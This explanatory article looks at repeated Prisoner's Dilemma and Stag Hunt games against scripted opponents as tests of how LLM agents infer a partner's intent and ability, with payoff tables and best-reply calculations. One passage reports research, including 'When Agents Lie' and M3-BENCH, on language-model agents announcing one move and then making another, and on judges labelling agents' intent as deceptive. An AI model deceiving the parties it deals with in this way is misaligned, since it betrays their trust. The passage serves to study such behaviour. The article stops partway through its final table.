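# Repeated games with scripted opponents as tests of cooperation and inference in AI agents

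## The two games and the reason for scripting the opponent

Researchers who study cooperation in AI often have a model play a simple two-player game many times against a scripted opponent, a program that follows a fixed rule the researchers chose. The researchers know how often the program will cooperate and how reliably its moves succeed, but the model receives only the rules, the moves so far and the points. It has to work out from these what kind of partner it faces and how to play. Two games recur in this research, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

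The player under test is a language-model agent, which *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes as any system that relies on a large language model as its core unit for reasoning, planning and decisions. The agent receives the game as text. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues described the payoffs in plain sentences and sent this description each round with an updated record of the earlier rounds and a question about the next move.

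### Reading a payoff table

A payoff table lists what both players earn for every combination of choices. In the tables here the rows are the agent's choices, the columns are the opponent's, and each cell gives the agent's points first. These are the numbers that Akata and colleagues used for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
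| **Agent defects** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

If the opponent cooperates, the agent earns 8 points by cooperating and 10 by defecting. If the opponent defects, the agent earns 0 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Defecting therefore earns more points in both cases, and because the table is symmetric, the same is true for the opponent. If both players defect for this reason, they get 5 points each, when they could have had 8 each by cooperating.

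The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general definition in terms of four payoffs: T (temptation) for defecting alone, R (reward) for joint cooperation, P (punishment) for joint defection, and S (the "sucker" payoff) for cooperating alone. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S, which in this table is 10 > 8 > 5 > 0. For repeated play, theorists usually also require R to be at least the average of T and S. Here R is 8 and the average is 5. Without that condition, two players could earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every time.

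Raise the reward above the temptation and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau: two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either of them can go off and catch a hare alone. Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, used this version:

| | Opponent hunts stag | Opponent hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
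| **Agent hunts stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 2 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

A game is a Stag Hunt if R exceeds both T and P, and both of these exceed S. In this table T and P are both 2, because a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. If one player hunts stag, the other does best to join, since hunting hare would earn 2 points instead of 5. The risk in hunting stag is that the partner will hunt hare. Some authors therefore call the Stag Hunt purely collaborative, while the Prisoner's Dilemma mixes common and conflicting interests.

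A best reply is the choice, or over many rounds the strategy, that earns the agent the most against a given opponent. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply is to defect against any opponent, but in the Stag Hunt it depends on what the opponent is likely to do. Suppose the opponent hunts stag with probability w and never makes a mistake in carrying it out. Hunting stag then earns the agent 5w on average and hunting hare earns 2, so stag is better when w is above 0.4.

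That threshold depends on the payoffs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a shared stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3, so the agent should hunt stag only if w is above 0.75. An agent that has no idea what its partner will do, and so assumes even odds, should hunt hare in that version but stag in the one that Abdurahman and colleagues chose. Game theorists call hare hunting "risk-dominant" when T + P is greater than R + S, which is true in the encyclopedia's version (6 against 4) but not in Abdurahman and colleagues' (4 against 5).

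### What repetition adds

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game for many rounds and see what happened in earlier ones. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes the rules as staying the same in every repetition, while only the history grows and the end, if there is one, gets closer. The agent can use this history as evidence about its partner. After one round it has seen a single move, and after fifty it can estimate quite well how often its partner cooperates.

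Repetition can also give the agent's choices later consequences, but only if the opponent responds to them. Defecting now may bring defection in the next round, and cooperating may bring cooperation. A memoryless opponent's choices do not depend on earlier rounds, so the agent can learn from them but cannot influence them, and its best strategy is to play the single-round best reply every time. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, this means always defecting, even against an opponent that always cooperates. The agent's best move is therefore the same whether or not it can predict the opponent. In the Stag Hunt, the best move depends on what the opponent does, so an agent that predicts wrongly loses points.

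If both players know when the game ends, a self-interested player defects in the final round because there are no later rounds to affect. The second-to-last round then can't affect the last one, so the player defects there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not play this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they behave in long games of known length much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. The argument also depends on the other player being rational and reasoning the same way. A script that reciprocates cooperation breaks this assumption, so an agent playing against it may earn more by cooperating for most of the game, even if it knows which round is last.

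### Why the experimenter writes the opponent

A partner that defects in three of the first ten rounds may be unreliable, or may be a good partner on a bad run. A program that cooperates with probability 0.85 will defect three or more times in ten rounds about 18% of the time, so the record is consistent with both a fairly cooperative partner and a mediocre one. When two people or two language models play each other, nobody can look up which is true. Observers can compare their impressions, but they may all agree and still be wrong.

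Psychologists have had the same problem with human judges. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring the Generalization Process from Past Behavior to Predicting Future Behavior*, criticised an earlier study in which participants read about fictitious people and predicted what they would do next. Because fictitious people have no next act to check a prediction against, the "correct" answer was only the one the researchers had picked. Harris and colleagues instead recorded 60 real people as they gave money to charities, estimated lengths of time, and decided whether to keep or share the profit on an investment. Other participants then saw the records of the charity and time tasks and chose whether to invest with each person. Their choices could be checked against what each person did with the money, but not against whether that person was trustworthy in general, which is the trait the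 participants would have been inferring.

Scripting the opponent lets the experimenter check the agent's judgments of it against known settings. In the set-up of Abdurahman and colleagues, the opponent has two settings: its intent, the probability that it chooses the cooperative action, and its ability, the probability that the chosen action succeeds. The agent has to say whether the opponent is cooperative and whether it is competent. Each answer is scored by whether the corresponding setting is above one half.

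Experimenters can also replay a script. Two models, or one model under two prompts, can face a memoryless opponent that makes exactly the same moves in the same order, so any difference in play comes from the agents. Experimenters can also vary the opponent's intent or ability while holding the other fixed, which is rarely possible with real partners. Abdurahman and colleagues combined intents of 0 and 1 with abilities of 0 and 1, added noisier opponents with settings of 0.15 and 0.85, and had the agent play 50 rounds against each, with 25 runs of every configuration. If the agent treats a willing partner that always succeeds differently from a willing partner that always fails, the difference must come from the partner's ability or from randomness in the model's own answers, much of which averages out over repeated runs.

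The drawback of scripting the opponent is that "intent" can only mean how often the program chooses the cooperative action, since the program has no motives. The experimenter can score the agent's estimate of that frequency, but cannot check any further claim about motives because no setting in the program corresponds to it.

### Inferring, choosing well and being disposed to cooperate

A single "cooperation" score from a test like this could measure at least three separate things: whether the agent correctly infers what its partner is like, whether it responds well to that kind of partner, and whether it tends to cooperate at all. An agent can do well on one and badly on another.

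The study by Akata and colleagues shows that an agent that cooperates more does not always score closer to the maximum. Its opponents included three hand-written ones: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and one that defected in the first round and then always cooperated. The strongest model tested was GPT-4, which dates from 2023 and is weak evidence about current systems, but the logic of the test still applies. Against the opponent that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points, while defecting throughout would have earned 100. Against the opponent that defected once, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, scored zero in that round, and never cooperated again. It finished with 90 points out of a possible 95.

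To check whether GPT-4 had failed to notice that its partner had turned friendly, Akata and colleagues told it outright that the other player would defect once and cooperate otherwise. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, which is the best reply and earns the full 95 points. It cooperated less than before, when it had to infer the other player's strategy. The researchers call the original behaviour unforgiving, which is a fair description of a disposition, but its score was close to the best available. Similarly, the score cannot show whether GPT-4 gave up 20 points against the unconditional cooperator because it missed an opportunity or because it was willing to leave it alone.

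*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) measures the gap between inferring an opponent's strategy and choosing a move more directly. Three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) played repeated games with varied payoff tables against memoryless opponents. A linear readout, trained on the model's internal activity just before it chose a move, estimated the opponent's strategy. In about 95% of games, the best reply to that estimate would have earned the model more than its actual play did.

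For Llama, the estimate was good enough to support 96.2% of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the opponent would have allowed. Yet Llama's own choices closed only 34.4% of the gap between random play and the best possible play. A readout trained by outsiders can find information that the model never uses, and Sobotka and colleagues do not equate their "internal beliefs" with beliefs in the philosopher's sense. But they found the same shortfall with the models' stated estimates, since best replies to what the models said about their opponents would also have earned more than the models did. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has misread its partner, because it may have read the partner well enough and then chosen badly.

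### Where the method came from

The Prisoner's Dilemma began as an experiment with people. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, persuaded two colleagues to play a game with this payoff structure a hundred times. They wanted to know whether the players would both defect, as theory predicted, but the players often cooperated. John Nash, whose theory made the prediction, commented on a draft of their report that cooperation over a hundred rounds was no argument against defecting in a single one. He also doubted that people could reason backwards through so many moves. Albert Tucker came up with the story of the two prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

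When two people play each other, each player's behavior depends on the other's, so it is hard to tell who caused what. Psychologists later replaced one player with a preset program of moves so that every subject could face the same partner. They wanted to see how people reacted to different kinds of treatment.

Programs began playing both sides in the early 1980s, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit strategies for a computer tournament. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won. It won again in a second tournament with 63 entrants (62 according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games*), all of whom had seen the first results.

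Later work has made tit-for-tat look less special, partly because other ways of running the tournament favour other strategies. The more durable lesson for test design is that no strategy is best against every opponent. Constant defection wins if the other programs ignore the past, but constant cooperation does better if they begin by cooperating and punish a single defection forever. An agent's score therefore always depends on which scripts it plays against. Researchers could observe only the moves of Axelrod's entrants, whereas they can also ask a language model to describe its partner during a game.

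Abdurahman and colleagues base what they ask about on a different line of psychology, a 2007 article in which Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and Peter Glick argue that people judge one another mainly on warmth (roughly, whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can act on those intentions). These correspond closely to an opponent's intent and ability.

It is less clear how far such judgements guide people's choices. Participants in experiments by Harris and colleagues inferred warmth and competence from the records they saw, but their estimates of what people normally give to charity predicted whom they trusted with money better than their trait ratings did. The same paper gives the usual correlation between a person's traits and their behaviour across situations as only about 0.30. A scripted opponent with fixed settings follows its "traits" in every round, so it is much easier to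 judge this way than a person.

Abdurahman and colleagues built a prompting method, Explicit Trait Inference, in which the agent rates its partner's warmth and competence before deciding what to do. The method splits these two dimensions into eight traits, including trustworthiness, maliciousness, reliability and adaptability, each rated from 1 to 7. The scripted opponent has only two settings, so the script can't be used to check individual trait scores, such as the 5 for trustworthiness and 1 for maliciousness that the agent gave a competent but uncooperative opponent in one Stag Hunt run.

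## Setting the opponent's intent and ability

In Abdurahman and colleagues' set-up, a program makes two random draws for the opponent in every round. The first picks the cooperative choice with probability w, which represents the opponent's intent. The second makes the choice succeed with probability c, which represents its ability. Neither draw depends on the other or on earlier rounds. The agent's own choices always succeed, so any failure in the record is the opponent's.

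Scripted opponents in other studies often have no ability setting. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), for example, had models play cooperation games against 13 strategies from game theory. Ten of these react to earlier rounds. The other three always cooperate, always defect, or choose at random with even odds, so their values of w are 1, 0 and 0.5. All three have a c of 1 because their choices always take effect. A model facing them never has to work out whether a bad result came from unwillingness or lack of skill, because they never try to cooperate and fail.

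### Clean and noisy opponents

If w and c can each be only 0 or 1, there are four possible opponents. These are the clean types, which behave the same way in every round:

| Type | w | c | Behaviour in the Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing and skilled | 1 | 1 | Always hunts stag and succeeds |
| Willing but unskilled | 1 | 0 | Always hunts stag and fails |
| Selfish but skilled | 0 | 1 | Always hunts hare and catches it |
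| Selfish and unskilled | 0 | 0 | Always hunts hare and catches nothing |

The noisy types use probabilities of 0.85 in place of 1 and 0.15 in place of 0. In a 50-round game, a noisy partner that is willing but unskilled hunts stag 42 or 43 times on average and succeeds in about 6 of those attempts.

The invented history below shows five rounds of the Stag Hunt against two noisy partners. The agent makes the same moves against both. Each partner's entry gives its move and points.

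| Round | Agent's move | Agent's points against either partner | Willing but unskilled partner | Selfish but skilled partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stag | 0 | Stag, 0 | Hare, 2 |
| 2 | Stag | 0 | Stag, 0 | Hare, 2 |
| 3 | Hare | 2 | Stag, 0 | Hare, 2 |
| 4 | Stag | 5 | Stag, 5 | Stag, 5 |
| 5 | Hare | 2 | Hare, 0 | Hare, 2 |

The willing partner hunts stag in four of the five rounds but catches one only in round 4. The selfish partner hunts stag only in round 4, and all its hunts succeed.

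### What the agent has to see

The agent earns 9 points against each of these two partners, in the same order. An agent that saw only its own points could not tell the partners apart, because it scores 0 for hunting stag whether the other player tries to hunt stag and fails or catches a hare instead.

Seeing the opponent's points as well helps, but the agent also needs to see the opponent's choice. In this version of the Stag Hunt, when the opponent fails, neither player's points depend on which animal it was hunting. Abdurahman and colleagues show the agent the full history of both players' actions and outcomes, so that it can infer intent from the opponent's choices and ability from whether those choices earned what they should have. The agent can then estimate w and c separately.

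Many models of noisy games work differently. If a move fails, it turns into the opposite move, and the other player sees only the move that came out. Game theorists speak of a "trembling hand". There are then two ways for the agent to see cooperation: the opponent chose to cooperate and succeeded, or it chose to defect and slipped. The probability of seeing cooperation is

wc + (1 − w)(1 − c)

A willing and skilled partner with w = c = 0.85 appears to cooperate with probability 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745. For a selfish and unskilled partner with w = c = 0.15, the probability is 0.0225 + 0.7225, which is also 0.745. Because the rounds are independent, there is no pattern over time to separate the two partners either, so playing more rounds would not help the agent tell them apart. With the clean types, a selfish partner that fails every time cooperates in every round.

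The agent would confuse other partners besides these two. Rearranging the formula shows that the rate of visible cooperation differs from one half by exactly 2(w − ½)(c − ½). The agent can estimate this product from the record, but not w and c separately. A partner that chooses to cooperate 74.5% of the time and never slips would also produce the same record. If c is one half, the agent sees cooperation half the time whatever the opponent intends.

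Sometimes an attempt to cooperate can fail but an attempt to defect always works. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), a theoretical study of cooperation based on reputation, considers this case, in which people who mean to cooperate sometimes can't, for example because they lack the resources. The rate of visible cooperation is then w times c. The table compares all three arrangements for the noisy types.

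| Noisy type | Choice and success both visible | Failure flips the move | Only cooperation can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing and skilled | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.7225 |
| Willing but unskilled | 0.85 and 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.1275 |
| Selfish but skilled | 0.15 and 0.85 | 0.255 | 0.1275 |
| Selfish and unskilled | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.745 | 0.0225 |

In the last two columns, the willing but unskilled partner looks exactly like the selfish but skilled one. This is the more damaging confusion, because the main reason for giving the opponent two settings is to tell those partners apart. But when only cooperation can fail, a high rate of visible cooperation is good evidence that the partner is both willing and skilled. If the product of w and c is 0.7225, each must be at least 0.7225, because neither can be more than 1.

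### Making hidden intentions recoverable

One solution is to tell the agent how often moves fail. If it knows that c is 0.85, a visible cooperation rate of 0.745 can only come from a w of 0.85. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, took this approach with agents that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by updating explicit probabilities (they are not language models). Each intended move flips with a probability ε that the agent knows. Suppose that the agent sees a defection, and that before the round it gave probability p to the partner meaning to cooperate. The probability that the partner did mean to cooperate and slipped is now

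εp / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p))

With ε at 0.15 and p at 0.95, the probability that the defection was an accident is about 77%. At a p of 0.85 it is exactly one half, and at any lower p the defection was more likely deliberate. In general, a single defection is more likely to be accidental than deliberate only when p is greater than 1 − ε.

Mahadew and Shock acknowledge that knowing the true error rate gave their agent an advantage over the simpler comparison agent, which treated every visible move as intended. They suggest that later versions could infer the error rate and the intention together. This would not work against a memoryless opponent, because the agent could learn only the product of the two deviations from the record. Its separate estimates of the error rate and the intention would depend on its starting assumptions.

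The experimenter can also show players the intended move. In *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015), participants played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which every move had a one-in-eight chance of flipping. Participants who saw both the intended and the actual move cooperated more than those who saw only the actual move: 60% versus 32% of decisions when cooperating brought the partner a small benefit relative to its cost, and 75% versus 59% when the benefit was large. The data for participants who saw only the actual move came from an earlier experiment that matched partners by a different procedure, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but the gap at the smaller benefit is large.

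When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, participants matched the intended one on their next move 82% of the time. Participants who could not see intentions relied more on strategies that took several past rounds into account. Rand and colleagues think many of them were trying to work out what their partners had meant to do. Hiding the opponent's intended moves therefore gives the agent a different and harder task than showing them, even if w and c are the same.

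Letting the opponent announce its intentions is less reliable. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), people could tell their partners which move they meant to make. Most of the messages were honest, but most participants lied at least occasionally. If a scripted opponent made such announcements, the experimenter would have to choose how often it lied, and the agent would have to infer that rate as a third number.

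### When the evidence depends on the agent's own move

Even when the agent sees both players' moves and points, it can't always tell whether the opponent succeeded. In the Stag Hunt that Abdurahman and colleagues used, two stag hunters get 5 points each if the opponent succeeds and nothing if it fails. An opponent hunting hare gets 2 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, whatever the agent does. But if the agent hunts hare while the opponent hunts stag, the agent gets 2 and the opponent gets 0 whether or not the opponent succeeds, because a lone stag hunter always gets nothing.

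Abdurahman and colleagues illustrate their method with a short sample history that contains a round like this, in which the agent hunts hare for 2 points and the opponent hunts stag for none. The agent can learn from that round that the opponent was willing to cooperate, but it can't learn anything about the opponent's ability. Round 3 against the willing partner in the invented history above is another example.

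An agent that hunts hare in every round against a clean willing partner never finds out whether the partner is skilled. If the partner is skilled, the agent earns 2 points a round when it could earn 5. Hunting stag for one round would show whether the partner is skilled, and the agent would give up 2 points if the partner turned out to be unskilled.

Noise helps such an agent a little. A noisy willing partner hunts hare in 15% of rounds, and in those rounds the agent can see whether the partner succeeds. That gives 7 or 8 useful observations in a game of 50 rounds, compared with 50 for an agent that always hunts stag. These observations of hare hunting are evidence about stag hunting only because the script uses the same c for both actions. The agent may have no reason to assume this, since a person could easily be good at catching hares and very bad at catching stags.

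An agent that misjudges its opponent's ability may have reasoned well from the little evidence its own moves produced. An experimenter can check this by comparing the agent's answer with what the best possible reasoner would conclude from the same history, as well as with the true setting. The problem does not arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma that Abdurahman and colleagues used, where the opponent gets different points for success and failure whatever moves the players make.

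### How fast an ideal observer learns

The best possible reasoner here is an ideal observer, a calculation that gives the most accurate conclusion the evidence allows. The figures in this part are calculated from the opponent's settings and are not experimental results.

Suppose that the observer begins by treating every value of w between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians write this starting belief as Beta(1, 1). After n rounds in which the opponent has chosen to cooperate k times, the belief becomes Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the best estimate of w is its average,

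(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The estimate of c works the same way, except that n counts only the rounds in which the observer could see whether the opponent succeeded. This method, called Beta-Bernoulli updating, adds one imaginary observation of each kind to the actual counts.

In the invented history, the willing but unskilled partner hunted stag in four rounds out of five, which gives an estimate of 5/7 (about 0.71) for w. It succeeded in one of the four rounds in which its success or failure was visible, so the estimate for c is 2/6 (about 0.33). For the selfish but skilled partner, the estimates are 2/7 (about 0.29) for w and 6/7 (about 0.86) for c. After only five rounds, all four estimates are on the correct side of one half.

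An observer can be much more confident if it knows that w is either 0.85 or 0.15. A cooperative choice is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times as likely to come from a willing partner as from a selfish one, so each cooperative choice multiplies the odds that the partner is willing by 5.7, and each selfish choice divides them by the same number. If the odds start even, three cooperative choices in a row bring them to about 182 to 1. Four cooperative choices and one selfish one lead to the same odds, because the selfish choice cancels one of the four. The same ratio, written (1 − ε)/ε, appears in Mahadew and Shock's formula for how many defections an agent should forgive, where it measures how much one observation reveals.

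An agent can answer a yes-or-no question about its partner without doing any of this, by checking which choice was more common. For the noisy types, a majority count is right 85% of the time after one round, 94% after three and 97% after five. Mahadew and Shock report the same figure, 97.3%, for recognising a cooperative partner over five rounds with an error rate of 0.15. If the agent can also see success or failure in all five rounds, counting gets both intent and ability right about 95% of the time.

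A language model that is not told the possible settings should be less sure than these odds suggest. After three cooperative choices in a row, an observer that started with every value of w equally likely would put the odds that w is above one half at 15 to 1 rather than 182 to 1, though it would still conclude that the partner is cooperative. Any agent that counts properly should therefore be able to say within a few rounds whether the partner is cooperative, but an experimenter who asks how confident the agent is must first decide what it could have known about the range of opponents.

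### Whether a rate of cooperation is an intent

When the opponent's choices are visible, inferring its intent means counting them, much as one would estimate the bias of a coin. Abdurahman and colleagues contrast their method with reputation systems, which they say record what agents achieve but not why or how. But a script has no motives, so one tally of cooperative choices and another of successes would capture everything that can be learned about this opponent from the record.

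Other researchers use the word for something that counting would not reveal. For Mahadew and Shock and for Rand and colleagues, an intention is the move a player meant to make in a particular round, before any error changed it. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), language-model agents privately decide on an action and a strategy, announce an action to the other players, and then make their actual choice. This lets researchers compare what an agent planned, said and did. Under the scoring instructions in *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of social behaviour in mixed-motive games, a judge reads an agent's explanation of its decision and labels the dominant intent, using labels such as prosocial, self-interested, reciprocal and deceptive. Two agents that made identical choices could therefore receive different labels. Both methods try to capture motives, but they depend on a model's written account of its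 decisions, which may not reflect what produced them.

Motives matter when describing a partner, even in the Stag Hunt. A player who hunts hare may be selfish or may doubt that anyone else will hunt stag, and the rate of stag hunting doesn't show which. In Abdurahman and colleagues' example of a trait profile, the agent nevertheless attributed its opponent's hare hunting to self-interest. It also gave the opponent 2 out of 7 for adaptability because the opponent kept hunting hare after joint hunts had failed. The agent described the moves accurately, but the opponent was a memoryless program that could not have adapted.

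Two of the eight traits in these profiles are close to the opponent's settings. The prompt defines execution ability as how far the partner carried out its chosen actions, good or bad, which is nearly c. It defines goal alignment as whether the partner attempted choices that served the shared objective, regardless of success, which in the Stag Hunt is nearly w. Abdurahman and colleagues worded the definitions this way so that the agent would not mistake an uncooperative partner for an incompetent one. Separating those two judgments is an achievement for an agent, even if each is only a count.

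A stable rate gives a partner what it needs to predict an opponent's behaviour, which is a good reply to the objection that a rate is not an intent. Abdurahman and colleagues say that their method does not require language models to have human-like traits, only stable patterns of behaviour that are relevant to the task. For a memoryless opponent, this reply fully answers the objection, because w and c together determine the probability of everything the opponent will do. If two such opponents had the same settings but different motives, any strategy the agent used would have the same expected score against both, so knowing the motive could not improve its score.

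The reply is reliable only if the rate is stable and the rounds are independent. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes an opponent in its coordination games that alternates between two options. An agent that only counted would estimate a rate of 0.5 for each option and miss the pattern, which makes every move predictable. Counting also fails with a partner that cooperates to win the agent's trust and plans to defect once the stakes are higher. Until then, its record looks just like a sincere partner's, and only an agent that understood its motive would have reason to expect the change.

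## Choosing payoffs that make the inference matter

If the payoffs favour the same move against every partner, even correct estimates of a partner's intent and ability won't help an agent choose its move. Experimenters can check for this before running any games by calculating the best reply to each opponent they plan to use.

### Greed and fear

A player in a two-move game can have two reasons to defect, which *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls greed and fear. Greed is T − R, the extra points a player gets by exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating with it. Fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Akata and colleagues used, greed is 2 points and fear is 5. In the Stag Hunt from Abdurahman and colleagues, fear is 2 but greed is −3, because a player who hunts hare while the partner hunts stag gets 3 points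 fewer than if both hunt stag. Doubt about the partner is therefore the only reason not to cooperate in that game.

These two differences also determine whether the agent needs to know anything about a memoryless opponent. Suppose that the opponent cooperates with probability w and its moves always succeed. Defecting earns the agent wT + (1 − w)P on average, and cooperating earns wR + (1 − w)S. The advantage of defecting is therefore

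w(T − R) + (1 − w)(P − S)

The gain from defecting is an average of greed and fear, weighted by how often the opponent cooperates (w). In the Prisoner's Dilemma both are positive, so the average is positive for every w from 0 to 1, and constant defection is the best strategy against every memoryless opponent.

The agent can use w only to work out how much it gains by defecting. With Akata and colleagues' payoffs, the gain is 5 points a round against a constant defector and 2 against a constant cooperator. Letting the opponent's moves fail doesn't change this if a failed move becomes the opposite one, because defecting is best at any rate of visible cooperation.

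In the Stag Hunt, greed is negative and fear is positive, so cooperating is better only when w is greater than (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]. For Abdurahman and colleagues' payoffs, this threshold is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) notes that greed without fear gives the game of Chicken, which other researchers call Snowdrift. A game with neither is a Harmony Game.

| Greed | Fear | Game | Best reply to a memoryless opponent whose moves succeed |
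|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Prisoner's Dilemma | Always defect |
| No | Yes | Stag Hunt | Cooperate if w is high enough |
| Yes | No | Snowdrift | Defect if w is high enough |
| No | No | Harmony Game | Always cooperate |

An estimate of the opponent's intent can change what the agent should do only in the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift. An agent that expects its opponent to cooperate does best by cooperating in the Stag Hunt and by defecting in Snowdrift.

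### How collaborative the Stag Hunt is

Abdurahman and colleagues call the Stag Hunt purely collaborative, but other researchers classify it differently. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) counts a game as a social dilemma if it contains either greed or fear, so the Stag Hunt qualifies. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) includes a version of the Stag Hunt among its four mixed-motive environments for the same reason. A paper with "mixed-motive" in its title may therefore study games in which the players have nothing to gain from exploiting each other.

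"Purely collaborative" is also a looser description than "common-payoff". In a common-payoff game, both players receive the same reward in every outcome. Two well-known tests give the team a single score in this way: Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare and deliver dishes in a shared kitchen, and Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. The Stag Hunt is not a common-payoff game, because if one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter earns 0 and the hare hunter earns 2.

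That unequal outcome helps an experimenter test whether an agent can recognise a selfish partner. In a common-payoff game such as Overcooked, a partner has no selfish reason to choose the worse move. If it leaves the soup to burn, it loses as many points as the agent does, so it must be unskilled, confused, or following a plan that the agent hasn't understood. Such a game can still test whether an agent adapts to a weak or unfamiliar partner.

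The general form of the Stag Hunt allows slightly more conflict than Abdurahman and colleagues' table. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) requires only that a player who plays safe while the other hunts earns at least as much as when both play safe, and less than when both hunt. If playing safe earns more when the partner hunts than when both play safe, a player who has decided to play safe benefits from the partner's failed hunt. In Abdurahman and colleagues' table, a player who plays safe earns the same amount whatever the partner does.

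Even players who want to cooperate have to agree on an outcome. When players choose without randomizing, the Stag Hunt has two equilibria: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. In each, neither player can do better by changing their choice alone. Joint stag hunting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it gives both players more, but joint hare hunting may be risk-dominant, meaning that hare is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), which studies how language-model agents coordinate when the information they share is corrupted, credits this contrast to the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten.

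Joint stag hunting is also risk-dominant with Abdurahman and colleagues' payoffs, but not with the Stanford Encyclopedia's. A model that hunts hare in the encyclopedia's version may simply be cautious, while in Abdurahman and colleagues' version it would need some evidence to justify caution about the partner's choice. *Be Careful Who You Trust* also cites theoretical work in which small, persistent shocks push players towards the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run, but it warns that such theories don't establish that language-model agents form beliefs in the same way.

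### What happens when the opponent fails

Abdurahman and colleagues' opponents can fail, so each of the opponent's choices needs two columns. Each cell again gives the agent's points first. This is their Stag Hunt:

| | Opponent's stag hunt succeeds | Opponent's stag hunt fails | Opponent's hare hunt succeeds | Opponent's hare hunt fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
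| **Agent hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, staying silent is the cooperative move and testifying is the defection:

| | Opponent's silence succeeds | Opponent's silence fails | Opponent's testimony succeeds | Opponent's testimony fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent testifies** | 0, −10 | −5, −5 | −2, −2 | −5, −10 |
| **Agent stays silent** | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −5 | −10, 0 | −0.5, −5 |

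If the opponent's moves always succeed, the second table is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 0, R = −0.5, P = −2 and S = −10. When the opponent's move fails, the agent loses 5 points if it testified and 0.5 if it stayed silent, whichever move the opponent was attempting. Abdurahman and colleagues explain that a failed defection may collapse into mutual punishment or backfire on the defector, but a testifying agent also loses 5 points when the opponent tries to stay silent and fails. The agent therefore does better by staying silent when the opponent's move fails and by testifying when it succeeds.

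### The best reply to each opponent

The agent has to choose before it knows whether the opponent will succeed, so it needs the average over all four columns. This is simple in the Stag Hunt. Hunting stag pays only if the opponent also chooses stag and succeeds, which happens with probability wc, so it earns 5wc on average. Hunting hare always earns 2. The agent should hunt stag when

wc > 0.4

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is easiest to compare the two moves case by case. With probability 1 − c the opponent fails, and silence is better by 4.5 points. With probability c it succeeds. Testifying is then better by 0.5 points if the opponent stayed silent and by 8 points if it testified, which averages to 0.5w + 8(1 − w), or 8 − 7.5w. Testifying is the better move overall when c(8 − 7.5w) is greater than 4.5(1 − c). Moving the c terms to one side gives

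c(12.5 − 7.5w) > 4.5

The next table applies both rules to the four clean and four noisy opponents. The averages are the agent's points per round, and hunting hare earns 2 in every row.

| Opponent | w | c | Average for stag | Best move in the Stag Hunt | Average for testifying | Average for silence | Best move in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing and skilled | 1 | 1 | 5.00 | Stag | 0.00 | −0.50 | Testify |
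| Willing but unskilled | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | Hare | −5.00 | −0.50 | Silence |
| Selfish but skilled | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | Hare | −2.00 | −10.00 | Testify |
| Selfish and unskilled | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | Hare | −5.00 | −0.50 | Silence |
| Noisy, willing and skilled | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.61 | Stag | −1.01 | −1.71 | Testify |
| Noisy, willing but unskilled | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.64 | Hare | −4.30 | −0.71 | Silence |
| Noisy, selfish but skilled | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.64 | Hare | −2.20 | −7.36 | Testify |
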